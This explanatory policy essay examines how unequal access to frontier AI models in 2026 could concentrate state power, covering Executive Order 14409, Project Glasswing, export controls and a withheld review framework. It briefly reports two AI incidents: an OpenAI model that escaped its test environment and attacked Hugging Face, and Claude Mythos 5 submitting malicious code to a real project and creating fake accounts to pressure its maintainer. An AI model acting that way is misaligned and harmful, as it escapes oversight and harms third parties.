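# Unequal State Access to Advanced AI and the Concentration of Power

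## What unequal access to advanced AI means

Unequal access to advanced AI means that a state and its public differ in which AI models they may use, when they may use them, with which safeguards, or with what knowledge of the rules. It became a practical issue in 2026, when some models had become so good at breaking into computer systems that their makers held them back from general sale. The United States government asked to see such models before anyone else, most visibly in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The policy is meant to keep these tools from criminals, but it also gives officials and selected firms access that voters, journalists and opposition parties lack. Several writers now ask whether this could help people in office gain power and keep it.

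### Frontier models and how people reach them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of tasks, such as drafting a letter, writing software and answering questions about chemistry. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence Markets* (2026) estimates that a model stays at the frontier for only a few months. The report measures the frontier by quality and price together, so cheap models can count as well as strong ones. It also finds that developers in the United States and China build the overwhelming majority of leading models, which means that very few governments have a frontier developer within their jurisdiction.

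Most people use a model through a company's service, either on a website or through other software that sends it requests. The model runs on computers that the company controls, so the company can read the requests, refuse them or close the account. A government can also order the company to cut off access. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to cut off all foreign nationals from two of them, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic suspended both for every customer, as Louise Marie Hurel recounts in *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI. *Power dilution and the AI chokepoint*, published by Australia's Lowy Institute, argues that the episode proved foreign users can lose a model overnight and have nobody to appeal to.

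A restricted programme is narrower, with the developer choosing which organisations may use the model and usually for what purpose. Anthropic judged an earlier model, Claude Mythos, too dangerous for public release and gave it to members of Project Glasswing, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, to find and fix flaws in their own systems. OpenAI offers GPT-Rosalind, a model for the life sciences, only to users it trusts, according to the Digital Rights Foundation's *Restricted Access to Advanced AI Models Raises Governance and Equity Concerns* (2026). The essay *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos* commends Glasswing as a precedent but notes the drawback that a private company now decides whose infrastructure matters enough to protect.

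Anyone who downloads a model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training, can run it privately if they have enough computing power. The maker of such an open-weight model cannot monitor how people use it or take it back, so many release plans put the weights last or leave them out. One developer interviewed for *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) would publish papers first, then offer a hosted service, and release the weights only when people understood the system's safety better. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes narrowing access as capability rises. Anyone could use weak teaching models anonymously, while frontier models would go to vetted organisations, and the provider would keep the ability to monitor, throttle, revoke, patch or retire them.

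Safeguards are the training, filters and usage rules that make a model refuse dangerous requests. In training, the developer rewards the model for declining to, say, write a computer virus. Filters, which engineers call classifiers, are separate programs that inspect the request and the reply and block what looks harmful. Usage rules are terms of service, which the company enforces by closing accounts. In *Locked Down*, AI policy writer Anton Leicht reports that the US administration accepted the public release of Fable 5 only after Anthropic had explained and demonstrated its classifiers at length. He adds that the same approach fails for open weights, because whoever holds them can train the guardrails out. A company running a hosted model can also switch the filters off for one customer, so two people using the same model may be able to do very different things with it.

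### Four differences

One form of unequal access is that some people or organizations may use a model and others may not. For example, an interior ministry and the arms manufacturer that works for it might have accounts for a model that finds security holes in banking software, while a newspaper investigating the ministry applies and is refused. Exclusive access is the extreme case, where only a small group can use a capability that matters for gaining or holding power.

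Timing looks like the mildest difference in access, but short leads can add up. If a tax authority receives one new model on 1 March and everybody else receives it on 31 March, the 30-day lead may matter little. Suppose instead that three companies each release a frontier model every four months, and an agency sees every model 30 days early. The agency then gets nine previews a year. If none of them overlap, it has a model that the public lacks on 270 days out of 365, though its lead is never longer than a month.

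A difference in safeguards is harder to see from outside than a difference in who has the model. Suppose a police unit and a group of defence lawyers both pay for the same model. It refuses to tell the lawyers how an investigator might have got into their client's locked phone, but it gives the police working instructions. A citizen who checked only the list of customers would conclude that both had equal access. There are decent reasons for such arrangements, and RUSI's commentary includes supplying models without guardrails to vetted experts among the reasonable arguments for tiered access.

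Access to the rules on AI can also be unequal. Suppose a small developer may not release its model because the model exceeds a secret threshold, while a large rival, whose staff hold security clearances, read the threshold months ago and designed its own model to come in just below it. The United States has a secret framework for reviewing models before release, though no evidence has emerged of anyone exploiting the secrecy in this way. The White House said that it had finished the framework by its deadline of 1 August 2026, but *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that it would not disclose the contents or who had seen them. The non-profit group Protect Democracy sued for the text a month later (*Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Protect Democracy, 2026). In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026)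 still listed who has access to the framework as something outsiders did not know. Governments can have access to models without keeping the rules secret. As RUSI's Hurel observes, the European Union's AI Office can also demand to examine models, but it does so under a published law.

These differences do not always favour the state. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump told defence and intelligence chiefs to fix their purchasing to close "the capability gap" between the public and their own workforce. A commentary in Small Wars Journal (2026) reads this as a tacit admission that classification and procurement rules had left soldiers behind ordinary customers. A list of permitted users is also a poor guide to who has a capability. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) uses the term "asymmetric proliferation" for what happens when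 well-resourced actors get round a restriction that stops everyone else. A state agency or a rich criminal group may steal a model's weights, buy access through an intermediary, or "distil" the model by training another one on its answers. A small charity can do none of this, so the same restriction may delay the charity by years and the agency by weeks.

### Testing a model and using it

Hurel separates access for governments, for independent evaluators and for defenders who repair their own systems. These categories rest on a simpler distinction between testing a model and using it. Testers learn about the model itself, such as whether it can design a pathogen or whether someone can trick it past its filters. They need access for a limited period and a defined set of questions. Users get practical results, such as a patched server, a translated intercept or a break-in, and want access for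 as long as the model is useful and for whatever comes up.

Testing a model's hacking ability is hard to separate from using it, because the test consists of having the model break into systems. If the target is a replica built for the purpose, the exercise is clearly a test. But if the model finds an unknown flaw in a widely used operating system, the testers now have a working method of attack. Whether they report the flaw so that the manufacturer can fix it, or keep it secret, depends on what other work their agency does.

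The US National Security Agency (NSA) both spies on foreign communications and protects American government networks. Under the executive order, its director decides which models the government's preview covers. The law firm Ropes & Gray notes in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that this gives the decision to an intelligence agency instead of a civilian regulator. Three days after signing the order, the President directed in the White House memorandum that national security staff get the most advanced models "without delay". By then the NSA was already using Anthropic's Mythos. *NSA Reportedly Uses Anthropic’s Mythos AI Despite ‘Supply Chain Risk’ Designation* (Curry, 2026) relays a leaked account that the agency was using the model defensively, to scan its own systems for weaknesses. TechSpot, citing the Financial Times, reports that the agency was using it for offensive cyber operations,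 with half a dozen Anthropic engineers on site, though it was unclear whether anyone had used it in a live campaign.

The agency that sets the threshold for early access also has operational uses for the systems it receives. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the 30-day window as time to examine new systems, but the clause in the order that provides for the access states no purpose. It leaves conditions on "use" to the voluntary framework, which the public can't read. An outsider therefore couldn't tell whether anyone uses the preview for operations.

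### Concentration of power and entrenchment

Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, define power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, including over the resistance of others, adapting a definition from the sociologist Max Weber. Power becomes concentrated when control shifts to fewer people, with fewer effective checks on them. A check is any person or body able to refuse, expose, overrule or replace those in power, such as a judge, a voter or a clerk who refuses to sign a document.

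Much of the writing on AI uses a far more demanding definition of concentrated power than this one. Stead and Hobbs are concerned with an extreme case in which a small group disempowers most people and nobody can reverse it. *New 80k problem profile*, which introduces a longer study by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes "huge amounts of unchecked power over everyone else". Previews and partner lists fall far short of that. The lower definition suits them better because it lets an observer notice a change while the people it disadvantages could still undo it.

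Concentration of power differs from ordinary state strength. A state is strong when it can carry out its decisions, such as collecting taxes, vaccinating children or defending its border. It becomes stronger if its police get a model that can read a suspect's bank records in an hour instead of a year. This does not concentrate power as long as a judge must still approve each search and can understand afterwards what the model did. If either check is lost, power becomes more concentrated. Power can also become more concentrated without the state becoming stronger, as when the president of a weak state closes the constitutional court.

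Entrenchment is a concentration of power that its holders can protect against later removal by elections, courts or rivals. Levinson and Sachs (2015), in *Political Entrenchment and Public Law*, describe it as the ways in which incumbents insulate themselves and their policies "from the normal processes of democratic change". They argue that lawyers look too much at formal methods, such as changing election rules, and too little at functional ones, such as passing ordinary policies that "strengthen political allies or weaken political opponents". They acknowledge that functional entrenchment is hard to distinguish from normal politics, where every government rewards its supporters and hopes to win again. One workable test is whether an advantage would keep a government in office even after voters turned against it. A popular pension rise would not, so it does not count as entrenchment.

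### Four cases

A safety institute, a government body that tests models, might receive a new model 30 days before release, probably without safeguards, because the testers need to see what the filters hide. It then writes a report. In this case the state has learned something without weakening anyone's check on its power. The risk is that the institute delays the release. Leicht argues that early access gives officials a new option to intervene, which they may use quietly by running the tests slowly. If the institute can hold up a release indefinitely, on grounds that the developer can't see or contest, it has gained power over the developer as well as knowledge.

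If an intelligence agency uses the same model against foreign military networks, the state grows stronger, but the domestic balance of power may not change. The agency could also use it against reporters, judges or opposition politicians, which would weaken the people who could expose or overrule it. In the White House memorandum, the President forbids unlawful surveillance and the use of AI to censor speech, and makes commanders and agency heads answerable for compliance. Those are real limits, but these officials are inside the chain of command, and because the operations are secret, an outsider would struggle to know which kind of target the agency had chosen.

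Admitting a hospital as a trusted partner (an organisation outside government that may use a restricted model before the public) is mostly harmless. The executive order mentions rural hospitals among the operators that should get help. A hospital can use the model to find and fix weaknesses in its own network, but this gives it no control over anyone else. According to *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, it gets a head start only if it installs its defences before attackers find a substitute for the model and before the public release. Choosing the partners, however, can be a source of power. The law firm Latham & Watkins points out in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* that the order does not define "trusted partners". An official who admitted hospitals in politically friendly districts and left out the others would be doing the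 sort of thing that Levinson and Sachs call functional entrenchment.

Finally, suppose a ruling party were on that list. It could make a plausible case for access, since hackers do attack political parties, and it could promise to use the model only to secure its own email. But its rival's email would stay exposed during the month of early access, and the ruling party could also use the model to find holes in its rival's systems. Voters need an opposition to replace a government, so putting the opposition at a disadvantage weakens a check on power even if the ruling party keeps its promise. One preview in a quiet year would hardly entrench anyone, but early access to every new model through several elections might well do so if the governing party's own appointees write the selection rules and keep them secret.

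A safety rule that gives hospitals access to a dangerous model and keeps it from criminals can turn into one that gives the ruling party access and keeps the model from the government's critics. The text of the rule may be the same in both cases, and it is hard to tell when the restriction has become a source of political power. It is also unclear whether anyone outside the government could see this happening while they were still able to stop it.

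## Why a state might be given more access than the public

Supporters of unequal access make four arguments. Some models are too dangerous to sell to everyone. Software makers need time to fix their products before criminals get the same tools. A government that is weaker than the groups it polices can't protect anybody's rights. And officials can't supervise AI companies without seeing what the companies have built. These arguments support different kinds of access for different lengths of time, so a government may have a good reason to test a model but no good reason to use it.

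### Dangerous capabilities in many hands

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the general case in his 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He imagines a world in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by running an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Most people wouldn't do it, but the few who did would be enough to destroy many cities. Bostrom thinks a civilisation that discovered such a technology would need extremely effective preventive policing and strong global governance to survive.

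Vetting users is attractive because it limits how many people could misuse the tool. Suppose one person in ten million would use it for mass murder. If 100 million people have it, about ten would do so. If only 1,000 people have it, and they are no more dangerous than anyone else, the expected number falls to 0.0001. But this estimate covers only individuals acting alone. The 1,000 people have an employer, which could misuse the tool as a matter of policy.

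In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang apply similar reasoning to AI. Their example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that, despite its limited expertise, killed 13 people and injured more than 5,000 by releasing the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995. They argue that a capable model could help a similar group design and spread a pathogen. They would let a technology spread when it favours defence, and restrict it when it favours attack and the damage could be catastrophic.

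*Superintelligence Strategy* gives the state a special role because much of the knowledge about weapons of mass destruction is classified. Officials would run mandatory tests of whether a model could help a novice build such a weapon. A virologist who proved her identity and her need could also use the restricted capabilities. The paper rejects a government project to monopolise superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks) because rivals could see it from space and would have strong reason to sabotage it. It describes non-proliferation as "not a permanent solution" and calls on governments to use the time this gains to strengthen infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment.

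This argument supports testing by officials with security clearances, and keeping a model from the public while attack remains much easier than defence, but it gives little support for operational use. A health agency might need a pathogen-designing model for vaccine work, but the armies of most states could not lawfully use it to make a weapon, because those states have promised under the Biological Weapons Convention never to develop biological weapons.

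Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher who co-founded the teaching organisation fast.ai, criticised early proposals of this kind in his 2023 essay *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*. He argued that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model will never do harm, just as nobody can guarantee this of a computer. A law demanding such a guarantee would in practice leave the full models to governments and a few large companies. In his view, the law would be unnecessary if the models are weak, and would create a dangerous imbalance of power if they are as powerful as its supporters fear. Howard would regulate harmful uses instead. That works when the law can deter the user or undo the damage, but it would do little to stop a cult whose members are willing to die in an epidemic they start.

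Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, prefer resilience to non-proliferation. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, so restrictions will eventually fail and leave a society that relied on them with weak defences. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) also expects access controls to gain time but not to last.

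Resilience works better against some threats than others. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists forty-four effects that AI may have on cyber conflict and finds no single answer to whether AI favours attackers. Hendrycks and his co-authors accept that frequently updated software such as the Chrome browser can hold up well, while a water plant may run old programs that nobody can safely interrupt. There is no quick patch for a new biological virus, so the case for restricting access is strongest in biology.

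### Letting defenders patch first

A model that finds security holes in software can help both the people who fix them and the people who exploit them. "Differential access" means shaping who can use such a model so that defenders gain more than attackers. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) say in *Beyond Glasswing* that they coined the term in a May 2025 report, when they were at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank. Under their approach, developers promote low-risk tools widely, offer riskier ones through tiers of access, and limit the most dangerous to a few defenders.

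A head start can give defenders time to fix flaws before attackers exploit them. A defender uses the model to find a flaw, confirms that it is real and reports it to the software's maintainer. The maintainer writes a patch and tests it, because a bad patch can crash the systems it is meant to protect. Then every user has to install it. Suppose that all this takes *d* days, that defenders receive the model *L* days before attackers do, and that attackers then need *a* days to find the same flaw and write a working attack. The defenders finish in time if *d* is less than *L* + *a*. If checking takes 5 days, patching 14 and installation 40, *d* is 59. If attackers need 3 days, a 30-day lead is too short and a 90-day lead is enough. As models get faster, *a* shrinks and defenders depend more on the lead.

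The best-known scheme began on 7 April 2026. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company gave its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview to eleven launch partners, including Microsoft, Cisco and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to work on open-source programs as well as their own systems. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free usage and promised a public report within 90 days. It did not plan to release Mythos Preview generally, but it hoped to sell similarly capable models once it could block their most dangerous output. It also suggested that an independent body might eventually take over this kind of work.

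In its update of 22 May, Anthropic estimated that the model had found 6,202 serious flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects. Human reviewers had checked 1,752 and confirmed 1,094 as serious. Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. A serious flaw took about two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked the company to slow down. Many reports were recent, so the number of patches was bound to rise, but there were clearly too few people to fix the flaws.

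In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members in more than 15 countries and predicted that many other companies would have models as strong as Mythos within 6 to 12 months. In August, ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) reported a $35 million fund of usage credits to help open-source developers and protect critical infrastructure. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes a larger scheme that security professionals with a paid Claude plan can apply to join. Glasswing's members have belonged to one tier of it since October.

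Glasswing was designed to favour whoever maintains important software, which is rarely the state. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had received access. But a ministry, like a water company, qualifies because it has a network to protect. The US government has since had a say in who may join, however.

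Ee and Kraprayoon support managed access but acknowledge that it delays useful products, makes a developer's claims hard to verify, and divides organisations into "AI haves and have-nots". Hospitals, ports and utilities may lack the staff to use a powerful model even if they get one. Ee and Kraprayoon compare a wasted head start to China's Covid policy, which kept infections low for two years. Too few old people were vaccinated in that time, and the policy ended in a wave of deaths. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, in *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, think company schemes are too limited and want the federal government to lead.

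Others doubt that tiered access is the right tool. R Street Institute's *AI Makes the Cybersecurity Game Faster, Not New* argues that defenders still have to find and patch bugs, as they always did, and that rationing the best models is not the most effective strategy. The EFF (Electronic Frontier Foundation), an American digital-rights group, cites an open letter in which security experts complained that US export controls on Anthropic's models kept defenders from using the best models while adversaries had nearly equal ones. According to *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* from CSIS, a Washington think tank, most assessments suggest that China either has such models or will have them in slightly less than a year.

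The case for giving defenders a head start therefore supports early access for anyone who needs to patch important software, until the fixes are installed, which usually takes months. It also counts against some state uses. An intelligence agency that finds a flaw and keeps it secret for its own break-ins leaves everyone else exposed, which defeats the purpose of the head start.

### A government strong enough to enforce the law

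Leicht worries about state control of AI, but he also gives one of the better explanations of why states seek it. In his account, governments established a monopoly on violence by disarming private armies, then kept it by taking charge of each powerful new technology, from tanks to supercomputers. He thinks that making very capable AI available to everyone would erode this monopoly, and that no government will accept that.

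In *AI and Leviathan* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023), the economist Samuel Hammond writes that the printing press, though only an information technology, led to civil wars and eventually helped to consolidate the nation-state. He expects widely available AI to be at least as destabilising. Earlier in the series he argues that gains in individual liberty can be oppressive, at least in the short run. If all your neighbours can forge documents and break into your email, having new powers of your own may be little comfort.

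In an interview with the research group Forethought, Hammond discusses attacks that swamp courts and regulators, much as hackers swamp a website with traffic. Suppose that a court can handle 100 claims a day and AI systems start filing 10,000. Each day's filings would take 100 days to clear, and a tenant contesting an eviction would lose her home before anyone read her case. The state would no longer be able to protect her legal rights, even though the law had not changed.

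The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that liberty survives only in a "narrow corridor" between a state too weak to keep order and a state strong enough to crush society. In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) think that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches skilled people across most mental tasks, could push a country out of this corridor on either side. Citizens could use it to build financial structures and false identities that no official could untangle. A government could use it to watch every CCTV feed continuously and punish every minor offence.

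Unlike the other arguments, this one supports operational use without an end date, since fraud and violence will not stop. But it supports only enough capability for the state to keep up with the people it polices. A government also has warrants, tax records and armed officers, so it doesn't obviously need a better model than the public has. If officials have strong models and citizens do not, the country moves towards the despotic side of the corridor, and Bullock et al. warn that centralised control by very few people is incompatible with free institutions. In *Future-Proofing Governance in the Age of AGI*, Bullock says that bad actors will easily outmanoeuvre a government that adopts AI too slowly, while one that moves too fast with too few safeguards risks AI surveillance.

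Supporters of state priority can answer that keeping up is not enough, because the police must stop every bomb plot while a terrorist needs to succeed only once. That is a fair reason to give the state a lead against a few grave threats, but it has little bearing on a tax office, where access to a model may not even be the main problem. Bullock and his colleagues cite a government fraud-detection system that correctly identified sham companies. Inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist, but the tax department had no clear process for acting on the warnings.

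### Supervising the companies

Anthropic decided on its own that Mythos was too dangerous to sell. The EFF thinks the company fed public anxiety about a modest improvement, and that regulators should be "cutting through the hype". Officials need to try the model to do that. Britain's AI Security Institute did, and according to Anthropic it found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-step cyberattacks. Independent testing would have mattered even more if the company had been hiding a danger instead of announcing one. IAPS's *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access* also puts evaluation first in its list of government tasks.

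The risk is that a government might use its power to inspect models to punish the companies that make them. The EFF says that the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk because the company had refused to let it use its models for autonomous killing and domestic spying. A court has blocked the sanctions for now. Leicht would reduce this risk by giving part of the inspection work to evaluators outside government. Two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated after an internal OpenAI model escaped its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He argues that if such groups test models better than the National Security Agency does, the government can't claim that only its intelligence services are competent to test them.

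Supervision justifies testing every frontier model, so the institution that does it may be permanent even though each test is short. Testers don't always need access before the public. A company can withdraw a hosted model if a later test goes badly, but it can't recall published weights, so the case for testing before release is much stronger for open-weight models.

### Secret rules and exempt officials

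Officials have good reasons to keep some things secret, such as an unpatched flaw or a test result that would help someone make a pathogen. But publishing the rules on who may use a model, for how long and for what purpose doesn't help anybody build a weapon. The software industry already makes this distinction. By convention, researchers publish a flaw 90 days after finding it, or about 45 days after a patch if that comes sooner, so the flaw stays secret for a while but everyone knows when the secrecy will end.

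For flaws that it could not yet describe publicly, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash of the details, a short code that anyone can compute from a text but nobody can turn back into the text. Once the company releases the details, readers can recompute the code and check that the company has not altered them. A government agency could do the same with its test reports.

The hardest question is whether to publish the threshold at which a model counts as dangerous. A hostile state might learn from it what American testers can measure. But developers have to know the threshold to comply with it, so secrecy mainly keeps it from the public. Officials could classify the test questions and still publish what the tests cover, who runs them and how a developer can appeal.

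None of the four arguments exempts officials from all rules. A model that can help one person kill thousands can help an official do so, and thieves can steal it from a ministry as well as from a company. Government testers also have accidents. In July 2026, while Britain's AI Security Institute was testing Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and cyber safeguards off, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported the incident in October in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, and says no harm resulted. It had a sound reason to switch off the safeguards, but that reason does not justify an exemption from the rules on containing a dangerous model.

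## How the US government gained first access to frontier models in 2026

Before 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to receive their major models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements left out other frontier developers and did not provide for public reporting on the tests. By the end of summer 2026, the head of an intelligence agency was responsible for deciding which models were dangerous, and officials were approving which customers could have them first.

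### From Mythos to the executive order

President Trump began his second term by cutting back oversight of AI, revoking President Biden's rules within hours of returning to office (O'Brien, Associated Press). In April 2026, Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview. NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) describes the alarm this caused in Silicon Valley and Washington. According to a law firm's analysis on the legal site Mondaq, Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber changed the administration's mind about oversight. The White House reportedly objected when Anthropic wanted to give more organisations access to Mythos, although no published rule yet covered who could have it.

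Trump postponed a ceremony for a similar order because he worried that it could weaken America's technological lead, but he signed Executive Order 14409 less than two weeks later, on 2 June. According to the Mondaq analysis, the government had considered a 90-day preview, but the signed order allows up to 30 days.

### The order, step by step

Section 3 of the order, as printed in the Federal Register, gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to build a system for reviewing models. They had to consult the White House and the Commerce Department. NIST, the Commerce agency that had been receiving models under the older agreements, therefore had only an advisory role in designing the new system.

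The agencies first had to write a classified benchmark, a set of tests with a threshold. A model that scores above the threshold is a "covered frontier model", which the order doesn't otherwise define. The benchmark measures only "advanced cyber capabilities", so it would not cover a model that could help someone design a pathogen but was poor at breaking into computers, even though the case for restricting access is strongest in biology. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts the secret benchmark with the European Union's AI Act, whose criteria for classifying systems are public.

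The NSA director then decides whether a model is covered, after consulting CISA, the Pentagon and two White House advisers. Developers can ask for a decision while the model is still in development. The order offers them no appeal, and section 5 rules out basing a court claim against the government on the order itself.

The developer of a covered model can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The word "other" implies that the government is itself a trusted partner, and it gets access first. The 30 days end with the release to the other partners, and the order sets no date for a public release, so the public might get the model later or never. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) also interprets the order as providing for a narrow release to partners after the government's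 access, rather than an immediate public one.

Under the order, officials and the developer choose the partners together to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure and to "promote secure innovation". The first purpose suggests partners such as hospitals, banks and power companies, but the second could cover almost any firm that develops software.

Section 3(c) disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", but this covers only what section 3 authorises. Section 5 preserves the powers that other laws give government departments, so the Commerce Department could still use export-control law against a model, and it did so ten days later.

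During the preview, officials' access is subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. Most of these protect the developer's secrets. The order doesn't define the requirement on "use", which might forbid an intelligence agency from using the model against live targets, or might only stop officials from sharing their accounts.

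The order also leaves open what happens to the security holes that testers find. Section 2 sets up a clearinghouse that finds flaws and coordinates patches, but section 3 doesn't require the NSA to share what it discovers during a preview. The Congressional Research Service expects agencies to use the preview to probe models for both offensive and defensive uses. A flaw they learn about in that month remains useful after their access ends, at least until somebody patches it.

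The Congressional Research Service also notes that developers can decline to take part, that the criteria may be too narrow, and that 30 days may be too short to find the risks. It adds that collecting sensitive details about many companies' models in federal systems would give thieves a single attractive target.

### The June export controls

On 12 June the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, sent Anthropic a directive about Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, and nobody had ever used this export authority to control access to an AI model. The directive concerned foreign nationals, but Anthropic cut off every customer. American export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner as an export even inside the United States, so blocking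 overseas connections might not have been enough, and Anthropic would have had to determine its users' citizenship before the deadline.

Officials first restored access to Mythos 5 for a limited set of "trusted partners" designated by government agencies. They did not publish the partners' names or how they chose them. The bureau lifted all the controls on 30 June, and according to Conner on the legal site Lawfare, both models returned on 1 July.

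This followed the order's sequence of government first, then partners, then the public, but applied it to models that were already on sale. The agencies had not yet finished the voluntary framework meant to govern such cases. There is a plausible safety reason for the eventual release, since by Leicht's account officials accepted Fable 5 after Anthropic showed them how its filters worked. This is a better explanation for the end of the controls than for the 90 minutes.

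### GPT-5.6 and the other developers

OpenAI received no such directive. Protect Democracy alleges that in late June the company privately agreed with the government to limit its newest models to partners the government had vetted. The allegation is made "on information and belief", a phrase American plaintiffs use for things they believe but can't yet prove. Conner also reports that OpenAI at first limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Forlini (2026), a reporter for Fortune, writes that officials worked closely with the company before the model's debut on 9 July. On 21 July Google said it had also given the government early access to a model, 3.5 Flash Cyber.

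Within six weeks of the directive to Anthropic, two of its main rivals had shown officials a model before release without being ordered to. They may well have thought a review sensible, and they had also just seen a competitor lose its two best products in an afternoon. The Mondaq analysis suggests that taking part may be close to mandatory in practice, and the Congressional Research Service advised Congress to consider how the Anthropic case would affect companies' compliance.

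It is hard to say how voluntary these agreements were without seeing them. A company has a real choice if it can refuse a review and release its model without consequences, but not if it expects an export directive to follow, whatever section 3(c) says about licences. Nobody has published an example of a developer refusing, so whether refusal has consequences remains untested.

### The unpublished framework

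On 14 July the White House announced the clearinghouse under the name GOLD EAGLE. Its press release did not identify the participating companies, the terms or the legal authority. The White House also disclosed little about the review framework that followed. According to Protect Democracy's complaint, an unnamed official acknowledged on 3 August that the finished text was not classified, but told reporters that this did not oblige the White House to share it with everyone.

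The next day several large technology companies went to Washington to review the text. Forlini calls it the current draft, so the framework may still have been changing. The companies could read the rules because they might choose to follow them, but their smaller competitors, their customers and the public could not.

People with quite different politics objected to the secrecy. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) quotes Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation of technology. He accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but saw none for hiding how the programme works. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, also criticised the secrecy. Samuel Hammond, who has argued that states need strong AI to survive, filed a freedom-of-information request for the text.

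Officials said they kept the document secret to protect national security and because it was still changing. The first reason could justify removing sensitive passages. The second is weaker, since governments regularly publish rules and then amend them, and companies were already working with this document. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a joint letter to the administration whose signatories include the Center for Democracy and Technology, warned that a lack of accountability would probably reduce public trust. It also argued that more open discussion would help the United States keep its lead over China.

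The Daily Signal also reported that the administration was considering extending the framework to open models. Protect Democracy describes the version finished in August as covering models whose developers do not release their code. An extension would give officials a say before open weights are published, after which their input could no longer have an effect. It would also reach small research groups and foreign developers, who are less likely than OpenAI or Google to be included in a private meeting.

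### The lawsuit and the 60 pages

On 7 August, Protect Democracy, which campaigns against authoritarian government, asked four agencies for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request federal records. Its *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026) sought the complete text within 20 business days. On 1 September the group sued the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), which coordinates cyber policy in the White House, along with the White House science office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export bureau.

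Its lawyers asked the court for a preliminary injunction, an early order to speed up disclosure. They argued that developers release new models every few weeks or months, and that officials can decide who gets access each time. By the end of an ordinary lawsuit, the rules might have governed several generations of models. The group sought disclosure of the procedure, the participants and the criteria for choosing them, but not the classified benchmarks or thresholds.

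The two sides reached an agreement in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four categories: the framework, the terms companies received for GOLD EAGLE, the documents identifying trusted partners, and the legal authority for both programmes. On 30 October the ONCD replied for all four agencies that it was withholding all 30 records it had found, totalling 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) gives details from the accompanying index, the list agencies write in such cases to justify each refusal.

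| Records withheld | Number | Pages | FOIA exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July | 1 | 7 | 1 (national security), 3 (secrecy required by another law), 5 (privileged government advice) |
| Draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Emails and one letter to AI companies naming cleared partners, 25 June to 17 September | 28 | 46 | 1, 3, 4 (confidential business information) |

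A list of withheld documents gives some evidence of how joint selection works. The ONCD explains that the partners' names come from confidential customer lists that it received for national security purposes. This suggests that the developer submits its customers and officials write back with those they have cleared. Officials sent 28 such messages in twelve weeks. The earliest is dated 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework, so officials were clearing customers before the rules for doing so were complete.

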